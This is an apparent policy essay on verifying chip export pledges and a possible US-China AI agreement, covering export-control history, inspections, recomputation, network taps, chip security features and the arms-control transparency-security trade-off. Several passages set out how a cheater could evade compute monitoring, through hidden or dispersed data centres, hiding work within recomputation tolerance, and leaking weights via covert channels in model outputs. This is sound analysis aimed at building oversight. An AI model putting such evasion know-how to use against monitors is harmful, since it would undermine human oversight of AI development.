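In the 1990s, the United States first tried to sell powerful computers to China on a promise of civilian use. The Clinton administration dropped the licence requirement for most civilian buyers in 1996, so exporters had to judge for themselves whether a customer was civilian. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO's *Export Controls*.

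Officials measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Exports to China needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS if the user was military and above 7,000 if the user was civilian. In February 1997 the American company Sun Microsystems exported a server of about 2,700 MTOPS, according to a charging letter from BXA, as BIS was then called. The sale was therefore legal without a licence only if the user was civilian.

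A Hong Kong company bought a server and resold it to a scientific institute near Beijing, a Commerce Department official told The Christian Science Monitor for *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?* The server ended up at a military research institute in Changsha, in southern China, that taught missile and rocket technology. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright raised the case with China's foreign minister in June 1997, and in September China asked for permission to send the server back, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Returns Supercomputer, Adopts New Rules in Advance of Summit* (1997).

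William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said that the incident "shows that the system works". The Washington Examiner opinion article *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?* replied that officials had discovered the diversion only because congressional committees asked them to investigate. Either way, the computer's return owed more to diplomacy than to inspection. China gave back one machine after the secretary of state complained, a method that would not work for thousands of chips.

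The penalties came much later and were small enough that a large company could treat them as a minor cost of doing business. In December 2003 Sun and two subsidiaries agreed to pay $291,000 to settle 24 charges, which also covered an export to the Egyptian army and breaches of other licences. The Hong Kong company paid $22,000 (the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports*, 2003).

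From November 1997, Congress required officials to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) that American companies sold to China, Russia and some other countries. In the first year, officials checked one of the 191 such computers sent to China and 103 of the 199 sent to the other countries.

GAO recorded why the other 190 went unchecked. China did not allow visits to the 105 exported before June 1998, when the two governments agreed on terms for inspections. Another 82 lacked a Chinese end-user certificate, which the terms required but American exporters did not yet have to obtain. Requests for the last three were still pending at the embassy or a consulate. More inspectors would have made almost no difference, since nearly all the checks were blocked by a lack of permission or paperwork.

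The terms also strongly favoured Beijing. According to Johnson, China regarded American requests as non-binding and decided whether and when a check took place. A Chinese ministry would carry it out, and American commercial officers could attend only if invited. China would allow no check once a computer had been in the country for six months, so a buyer could wait that long and then divert it without facing a check.

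The number of computers also soon became a problem. GAO later counted 1,924 high-performance computers that the United States had approved for export to China between November 1997 and August 1999. The Commerce Department complained that falling prices would soon make it impossible to check every machine, but it gave GAO no analysis to support this. AI chips are easier to check in one respect, because they sit together in large data centres, where one visit can cover thousands.

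### Visits since 2004

In April 2004 the two governments agreed on better procedures. That October Kenneth Juster, who ran BIS, said that American teams were making their visits on schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). BIS made about 600 visits worldwide that fiscal year. Juster also said that countries could expect easier licensing if they gave inspectors access, but not if they refused.

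Access had clearly improved. The absence of diversions is less informative, because visits on an agreed schedule give a cheat plenty of warning. Outsiders also could not tell how thorough the checking was. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, BIS approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials for China, and 903 of them required a visit after delivery. GAO knew how many visits took place but could not publish the number, because the Commerce Department said publishing it would help people who wanted to break the rules.

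In June 2007 BIS began a validated end-user programme, which let approved Chinese companies receive certain goods without individual licences. In return, the companies certified that they would use the goods only for civilian purposes, kept records and agreed to host American officials. BIS approved five companies that October. The Wisconsin Project, a US group that tracks arms proliferation, reported links between two of them and the Chinese military, according to Export Law Blog. One belonged to a group that supplied electronics to the armed forces. Boeing and a state-owned maker of military aircraft both held stakes in the other.

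The buyers had promised to host officials, but in the same month China's commerce ministry barred Chinese organisations from receiving foreign governments for export control inquiries without its permission. It also asked BIS to approve no more companies until the two sides had agreed on terms for visits. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) recommended suspending the programme until those terms were agreed. BIS replied that the missing procedures did not "pose a security risk", though it was considering suspension because the dispute reduced the programme's benefits for trade (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008).

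The governments reached an agreement in January 2009, and American officials began the visits. The terms are classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether inspectors can choose sites at short notice. BIS has since extended the programme to data centres in certain countries (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*). If negotiators want something similar for Chinese data centres, they should agree on the rules for visits with the Chinese government before approving any buyer.

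By 2022 visits had stopped again. Matthew Axelrod, then head of enforcement at BIS, told senators that China had not scheduled any checks in more than two years. On 7 October 2022 BIS began to penalise companies when their government blocked a check. If a visit had not taken place within 60 days of a request, BIS would start adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes it harder to buy American goods. After another 60 days without a visit, BIS would move the company to the Entity List, and exporters would then need a licence to sell it American goods (*US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*).

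The Bureau of Industry and Security added 31 Chinese companies and institutions to the Unverified List that day, including the memory chipmaker Yangtze Memory Technologies, and removed nine that it had been able to check, according to its *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022). Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explained that the second 60 days started immediately for those already on the list.

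China changed course quickly, probably mainly because of the threat. BIS soon removed another 27 organisations after successful checks, and Axelrod counted more than 90 checks in China over seven months (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China*, 2023). China also ended its strict pandemic controls that winter, which must have made visits easier, but BIS had noticed better cooperation by December, when the controls had barely begun to lift.

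The policy worked because Chinese companies wanted American goods and could press their own government to let inspectors in. That pressure would be weaker for H200s, because Beijing has been turning them away, and companies it has told to buy from Huawei have little reason to press for American inspections.

Ninety checks in seven months would easily cover the 20 visits in the example, but BIS has many other goods to watch. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), by the Commerce Department's internal watchdog (OIG), examined whether BIS makes its visits to China and Hong Kong on time. It notes that officers check less than 1 percent of the items that American companies send there each year. BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024 for all its work, up from 403 in 2013, but it had no long-term plan for how many people it needs (GAO). A chip deal could pay for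 more inspectors, perhaps with a small part of the 25 percent that the US government collects on sales.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Pledges to keep chips in civilian use do not cover smuggled chips, because the people holding them have made no such pledge. If the Chinese military can get smuggled chips, it does not need a licensed buyer to break the rules. In October 2025, a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a smuggling case. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Such cases show that smugglers can operate on a large scale, but not how many chips got through or how many reached the military.

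The Megaspeed case in Singapore is larger and much less settled. The US Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed only part of the story, in a joint statement reported in Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that American agents and Singapore police also inspected the company in person that June and interviewed Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman who used to lead it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry.

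The central allegation is that Megaspeed diverted advanced chips to China, but the authorities have not said publicly that they have proved it. The joint statement promised action over "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Singapore said it had investigated "potential false declarations" about servers that went to Malaysia and might have gone on elsewhere. Malaysia was still investigating whether chips had left the country. Renting the chips to Chinese customers was largely legal at the time, so having such customers does not show that the firm broke the law.

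Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the date Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). This does not show that the chips went to China. They may have come from dealers or server makers, who also sell Nvidia hardware. If the figure is right, Nvidia's decision to stop selling to a suspect buyer did not keep that buyer from getting more chips.

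The slow pace of the inquiry is probably the most worrying part of this case for a deal with China. The United States had help from the Singapore police, access to the premises and an interview with the company's former head. Seventeen months after that visit, Singapore and Malaysia were still describing what might have happened to the servers. Inspectors would probably get less help in China. Signal-delay checks would have helped, since Malaysia and China are far enough apart for the checks to distinguish a server in one from a server in the other. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, could lead to such checks being adopted sooner.

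### Which pledges the United States can check

| Pledge | Can the United States check it now? | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The chips stay in the approved data centres | Yes, if China admits inspectors who choose the sites and serial numbers | That nobody moves chips and returns them between visits |
| The buyer does not resell the chips | Mostly, because resold chips usually have to leave the building | That a change of ownership on paper has not put someone else in charge |
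| Only approved customers rent them | Partly, by comparing customer records with payments and workload | That an approved customer is not acting for someone else |
| Nobody uses them for military or intelligence work | Hardly at all, unless someone leaks or an intelligence agency gets lucky | Nearly everything |
| The military does not use models trained on them | No, and for published models the promise is close to meaningless | Everything |

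Inspectors can check pledges about who has the chips, but not the pledges Washington cares about most, which are about how the chips are used. A wider exemption could still require the pledges that can be checked, with random inspections at a few days' notice and no further shipments to a buyer who refuses one. This would stop a buyer from secretly handing a warehouse of chips to the army, and it would give officials a reliable count of how much American compute China has.

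Checking exported chips would not stop China's army from renting them through a respectable customer. American officials should therefore assume that some of the work done on any exported chips will be military, and approve only as many as they would accept if that were true.

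## How an AI agreement could be verified

Checks on exported chips would cover only the American chips that China buys. An agreement on AI itself would cover every large data centre in both countries, including those full of Huawei chips, and American companies would face inspection too. But negotiators could base the rules on things that inspectors can measure, such as the number of operations used to train a model, which is easier to find out than whether the model's users are civilians.

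### What would show a breach

Researchers have worked most on limits to the size of training runs. The two countries might agree, for example, that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Proposed limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). A breach would be either an undeclared job that kept a large group of chips working together for weeks, or a declared job that used more chips or time than its owner reported. Inspectors could confirm either without seeing the model.

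If the countries agreed on safety tests before release, a breach would be releasing a model that has no test record or differs from the one tested. Many Chinese companies publish their models for download, so anyone could compare the released file with the tested one. American companies mostly keep their weights secret and let customers send questions over the internet, so inspectors would need another way to confirm which model is answering. The rule would also have to cover models that companies use only in-house. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, engineers hope to make it possible to prove, among other things, that a model doing a company's own AI research has passed agreed tests.

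A ban on certain uses, such as attacks on power stations, would be much harder to check. The evidence would be in individual requests and answers, or in the damage, and inspectors would have to read customers' private messages, as they would to check civilian-use pledges. Rules on AI in weapons would be even harder to check. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford rated the chances of checking detailed rules of this kind as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025).

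Under a pause, any new training would be a breach. Inspectors would check that chips only run approved models, which is known as inference-only verification. Lui (2026) writes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that verifying a limit on training is arguably harder than verifying that there is no training at all, though a limit would let some training continue.

A cap on research would fall between a limit and a pause. In an example from Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a company that uses 66 percent of its compute to make its models more capable would cut that share to 20 percent and use 51 percent to serve customers. The evidence of a breach would be a false account of what the company's chips did. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that nearly every restriction short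 of switching off the chips depends on accurate accounts of their use, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

Whatever the rule, inspectors would need to know that the companies' reports are true, that nothing unreported is running in the listed data centres, and that no large data centre is missing from the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six "layers" of verification: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could verify all three things on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. In practice, most layers would start with a list of chips and in-person inspections of them.

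### Declared chips and inspections

Each government would first declare where its data centres are, who owns them and how many chips of each type they contain. The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to halt work towards AI smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

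At 40 percent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so that number is small enough to protect the ban. They would pass the lower threshold in under three weeks, so some runs that need approval could still go undetected. The rule would also bring many university computer rooms under supervision, since 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025.

Inspectors could compare the declarations with sales and factory records. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. China would have to open its chip factories to the same tracking, because outsiders can only guess at their output.

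Older chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Governments could exchange lists now. The main drawback is that a complete list would show a rival where the country's compute is, which would help it plan trade restrictions and, in a war, choose targets.

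Inspectors would check chip serial numbers, using the same random sampling as for exported chips. They would also compare the building with its plans and look for rooms missing from the plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does this at nuclear sites, and it leaves behind cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Even a thorough visit reveals little about how the chips were used a month earlier. Visits also expose a site's layout, equipment and some of its security arrangements. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections cause less alarm.

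### Records and partial recomputation

To check a company's account of a training run, inspectors would need records that the company cannot change without being detected. Suppose a company declares a 90-day training run. Every hour, its computers save a copy of the unfinished model and calculate its hash, a short string of characters that would change if the copy were changed. Nobody can rebuild the model from the hash. The company sends the hashes to the inspectors immediately and keeps the copies, the training data and the code.

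Months later, the inspectors pick an hour of the training at random. The company loads the copy of the model from the start of that hour into a trusted computer, repeats the hour's training and compares the result with the copy from the end. If the two match, that hour of the record is probably genuine. Repeating 20 of the 2,160 hours would take less than 1 percent of the original computing. Inspectors could check a model's answers to customers similarly, by asking the declared model a few of the same questions again.

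AI chips do not always give exactly the same result twice, because they may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a cheater can hide things within that tolerance. Software that repeats results exactly would remove much of this problem, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published some. A company could also invent records of training that never happened. Baker and colleagues think further tests could catch this, but researchers have not finished developing them.

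Recomputation can show that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would also compare the declared work with readings from power meters and other sensors, as they could for exported chips. Dean and Larsen concluded that a determined cheat could defeat a basic audit of company logs, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, a company with a million H200s could hide the work of 60,000, more than enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. This kind of accounting could show whether a company has cut its research by two thirds, but it could not rule out a single forbidden run.

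The trusted computer would have to handle the company's most valuable secrets, including its weights, training data and code. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard, where secret files go in and only the results of the checks come out. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the inspectors supply and protect the chips while the company controls everything that leaves the building.

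*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that separates the powerful machines that repeat the training from much simpler devices that calculate and compare hashes, so neither side has to trust a complicated chip made by the other. The neutral data centre is still a proposal, but Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of H200s.

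### Monitoring network traffic

Someone who trains a model secretly in a declared data centre still has to get the result out. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device to be fitted to every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector. An optical splitter on the inspector's line gives the company a copy of everything sent, so the company can confirm that none of its secrets are included.

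The inspector later picks some of the hashes and asks the company to produce the matching traffic inside a secure facility, where a computer checks whether a declared model generated it. Checking 3,200 random records would give a 96 percent chance of catching a company that had falsified one record in a thousand.

Ordinary internet traffic has plenty of room for hidden messages, for example in the timing of the packets. The device evens out the timing and overwrites unneeded fields with random numbers that both sides generate together, so that neither side can choose them. Hidden messages are harder to remove from a model's answers because small variations in the answers can also carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a very large data centre could leak a whole model through such variations in under three days.

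The inspector would see only hashes and times, but the company would have to store everything its customers sent and received for as long as the agreement required. Many customers would dislike that even if no inspector read the data. The device could also miss secret work whose useful result is only a few words long.

More taps on the cables inside the data centre would capture more of the traffic between chips. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap captures the traffic passing through its own level of the network but can miss messages that stay below that level, such as those between chips in the same rack. Recording everything that chips send each other would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment next to the chips.

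The device for outside cables has been designed but not built. A software simulation of it handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. But commercial equipment already does similar jobs at the higher speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### Security features built into chips

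The chips themselves could also provide evidence. Some AI chips already have secure boot, which should stop them from running unapproved system software, and confidential computing, which should keep data secret even from the machine's owner. A chip with both could sign a certificate identifying the code and data it had used to train a model. Inspectors would learn more from this certificate than from any outside sensor, and in principle the company would reveal nothing else.

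The UK government's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. These tests are meant to keep the model's weights hidden from the testers and the test questions hidden from the company. Such a pilot relies on the developer's cooperation, but a treaty has to work even if a government wants it to fail.

Researchers with small budgets have broken similar features in other products, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current AI chips would resist a determined state. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s, for example, would cost about $120 billion.

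Each country would also have to trust chips that the other had designed. Beijing already suspects Nvidia of building backdoors into its chips, and American inspectors would have to accept certificates signed by Huawei chips. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

Some researchers propose building chips that slow down or stop unless inspectors regularly renew their permission to run. Neither government is likely to give a rival the power to shut down chips its own economy depends on, although requiring several parties to approve any shutdown might reduce this fear.

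### Interviews and whistleblowers

Building a frontier model takes many people. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they probably leave out most of those who built and maintained the data centres. A secret project would need fewer people, but any of them could reveal it.

Inspectors could interview staff and check their answers for contradictions, or give staff a safe way to report a breach. Staff can explain what a project was for, which can't be determined from a power meter. They can also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement, so both sides would probably insist on a short list of permitted questions.

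Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them the quickest layers to set up. How well they would work is much less certain. A Chinese or American engineer who tells the other country's officials about a military project risks a spying charge, even if the treaty promises protection. Anonymous reports and regular in-person meetings would help somewhat. Interviews and whistleblower programmes may also become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering, because fewer people will know what is going on.

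The MIRI draft relies heavily on information from people because it would restrict research as well as training. Better algorithms exist as ideas and code, so inspectors cannot find them by counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Those interviews would be very intrusive, and researchers in both countries would have good reason to oppose them.

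### National technical means

Both governments already use satellites, intercepted communications and human agents, which are most useful for finding sites that a government has not declared. IAEA inspectors have often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

A program written by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

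The inspected country cannot control which of its secrets this layer exposes. The watching country also risks exposing secrets when it makes an accusation, since its proof may reveal an agent or the quality of a satellite's camera. An agreement could help by letting a government demand a visit to a suspect site without saying how it came to suspect it.

### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

A limit of 10²⁶ operations shows how these layers would work together. At 40 percent of its rated speed, one H200 would perform about 3.08 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so the run would take

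10²⁶ ÷ (3.08 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,500 chips.

At $30,000 each, the chips would cost almost $1 billion. They would fill more than 4,000 servers, and the site would draw about 33 megawatts day and night, roughly as much as 27,000 American homes.

That is more than three times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres. Cooling equipment usually reveals a site. A 10-megawatt data centre fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs rows of large cooling towers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them looks unusual from above.

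The electricity company would notice the load too. Factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock, so heavy use alone would not prove anything, but inspectors could use it to decide where to look. The suppliers of the chips and cooling equipment would have their own records.

A government that worked hard to disguise the site might still succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. A government hiding 32,500 chips would have to disguise the site in satellite images and electricity records, deceive its suppliers, and keep everyone who worked there quiet.

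A cheater could also use fewer chips and take longer. About 9,000 H200s could finish the same run in 325 days while drawing less than 10 megawatts. Inspectors would therefore have to watch sites much smaller than a 90-day run would require, starting the day the agreement took effect.

Better algorithms would make the problem worse each year. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, the run would shrink as follows.

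| Years after signing | Operations for the same ability | H200s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 33 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,800 | 11 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 3.6 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.2 MW |

After little more than a year, even a 90-day training run would fit in a site that satellites may miss. A single invention could make this possible sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of progress.

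Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but then inspectors would have far more buildings to watch. A 2023 study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A limit on compute alone would therefore slowly stop working, which is the best argument for MIRI's restrictions on research, even though they are unattractive.

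A cheat might also spread a training run over 33 sites with about 1,000 chips each. Each site would draw one megawatt and could use the same sort of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. Exchanging updates over long distances would make training less efficient, but Harack and colleagues assume for planning purposes that the loss will be small. Dispersal would make satellites much less useful, but it would require more buildings, deliveries and staff, creating more chances to detect the run through whistleblowers and chip tracking.

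The limit also fits older training methods better than newer ones. Developers now often have a model attempt a programming task or mathematical problem many times, then adjust its weights to favour the attempts that worked. Most of the computing can go into the attempts, which look much like ordinary work for customers. Counting only the adjustments would miss much of the training, so the attempts have to count towards the limit too. MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower ceiling of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model.

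A trained model can often do better when given more computing time per question. Limits on training cannot prevent this, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the trend toward using more computing time this way could weaken the agreement they propose. A ceiling on training would still slow the development of the strongest models, but over time it would become a less reliable guide to what a country's AI can do.

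### How long preparation would take

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. They thought engineers could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New security features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design new chips and customers would have to replace their old ones.

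Baker and colleagues were more cautious and gave no date. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Before anyone mass-produces the devices, engineers would have to build pilot systems and expert attackers would have to try to break them. The most precise monitoring might need millions of devices, one for each chip. One per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

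Recomputation algorithms have advanced significantly since then, but almost everything needed to turn them into a working system has not, according to Amodo's status report, as summarised in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The report grades the security of the recomputation servers, the correct installation of taps, and physical security and audits as not on track. Nobody had begun trying to break the recomputation method.

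Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team will try to defeat the monitoring, and it has promised to publish both failures and successes. Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) calls the engineers in this field a small group. Baker and colleagues list only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and between $2 million and $10 million expected for a wider group in 2025. The chips for the single training run in the example would cost about a hundred times the highest of these figures.

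The estimate of several months may be about right for building a device, but a reliable system also needs guarded buildings, trained inspectors and years of attempts to break it. Experts from both countries would have to take part, since either government would be foolish to accept a sealed box made by the other in its data centres. As a small start, American, Chinese and European researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November. It discusses how the two countries could develop checking methods that both trust, and notes that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

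If Trump and Xi agreed to a pause this month, inspectors could check it only with lists, visits, interviews and national technical means. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that data centres would probably have to shut down until better tools allowed them to reopen. Inspectors can easily confirm that a building has no power, but a shutdown would stop the AI services that businesses and the public use every day.

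An agreement on safety tests could start sooner and cost far less, because inspectors would only have to confirm that the models in use are the ones that passed, rather than account for every chip. They could already do this for the many Chinese models that anyone can download.

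## When rivals accept inspection

An inspector who can find a hidden training run can also learn how a company trains its models or which data centres the army relies on. A government may therefore refuse to let inspectors in even if it intends to keep the agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main reason rivals seldom limit their weapons, even though limits would save both sides a great deal of money.

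Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why rivals fail to agree on arms control, because a government can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect. But someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected side can safely allow, no agreement will work, even between two governments that would both have kept it.

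They also prove in their formal model that the two sides could always find a workable agreement if inspections revealed nothing of military value. This holds however tempting it is to cheat and however slowly the victim can respond, even if cheating might go undetected.

### A worked example

A simpler model shows how the trade-off works. All the numbers in it are invented.

Let B be what keeping the agreement is worth to a state, G what the state gains from cheating undetected, L what it loses if it is caught, and p the chance of detection. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. The state complies if B is at least that much, which means

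p ≥ (G − B) ÷ (G + L).

With G = 10, B = 4 and L = 2, p must be at least 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5, so inspectors need to catch at least half of all cheating.

The state must also prefer the agreement to having none. Suppose that having no agreement is worth 1, that the agreement is worth 3 more before counting exposed secrets, and that inspections expose secrets worth 5p. The state loses these secrets whether or not it cheats, so the loss does not change the detection rate needed to deter cheating. At p = 0.5 the loss is 2.5, which is less than the 3 the state gains from the agreement, so a deal is possible. If the secrets are more sensitive and worth 8p, the loss rises to 4 and the state does better to refuse, even if it never meant to cheat.

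| Situation | Detection needed | Cost of exposed secrets | Deal possible (cost no more than 3)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets cost 5p | 0.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Secrets cost 8p | 0.5 | 4 | No |
| A device hides most of the secrets, cutting the cost from 8p to 3p | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Secrets cost 8p, but the loss if caught rises from 2 to 10 | 0.3 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Secrets cost 5p, but the gain from cheating rises from 10 to 30 | 0.81 | 4.1 | No |
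| Secrets cost 5p, but half of all detections come too late to matter | 1 | 5 | No |

Inspection that protects secrets can save a deal even if it detects no more cheating. A heavier penalty for cheating can also save one, because a state with more to lose needs less monitoring. Negotiators tend to spend their time on inspection rules, but agreeing on penalties in advance might help as much and would expose no secrets.

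But inspection deters cheating only if the other side punishes the breaches it detects. If it does nothing, the cheat keeps the full 10. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington often lets violations go unpunished because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Washington would face the same temptation with an AI agreement negotiated alongside a trade truce, because American exporters could lose their tariff cuts if it punished a breach.

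### The historical evidence

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect his own life. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Many of the disputed sites were palaces where he lived, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. On captured tapes, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

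The tapes make this account of Saddam's motives convincing, but it is harder to accept the further claim that the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war without the trade-off. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and got into the sites they asked for, including palaces, but the United States still invaded four months later.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so countries could check compliance through spies and newspapers. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. France would then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.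 China may have a similar worry about AI, because accurate figures for Huawei's output could show Washington how much US chip controls hurt.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers, with inspections on each side's territory. The Soviet Union refused, and Coe and Vaynman found that American officials privately did not want Soviet inspectors in American factories either. Eight years later the two countries agreed on limits in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), because by then they could do most of the checking by satellite. Satellite images showed launch silos but not the missiles inside them, so negotiators limited the silos. A limit on computing power would similarly stand in for a limit on what AI models can do.

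According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off between inspection and security arose in some of the largest arms races in history, but that figure does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused, because governments may have had other reasons not to agree. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that today's rivals have much momentum towards arms control, even before they face this trade-off.

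Others put more weight on domestic politics. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification and recalls the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors. Coe and Vaynman reply that such domestic quarrels matter only because inspection is dangerous. If it posed no danger, both governments could accept whatever level satisfied their most suspicious politicians. That seems right but incomplete, because some politicians oppose any agreement with the rival and will describe every remaining doubt as fatal.

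### Why AI makes the trade-off harder

An AI inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, whereas a Soviet inspector who memorised the measurements of an American missile still had to build one. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training methods can be even easier to steal, since a valuable one may take only a paragraph to explain. In the worked example, this raises the cost of exposed secrets towards 8p or beyond.

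Harmless-looking records can also reveal secrets. Daley points out that a series of compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published papers. It could also store the data to analyse later with better AI, so the inspected country has to guess what today's records might reveal in five years. Daley fears a vicious circle in which one side restricts its data, the other becomes more suspicious and demands more access, and each demand makes the first side more cautious.

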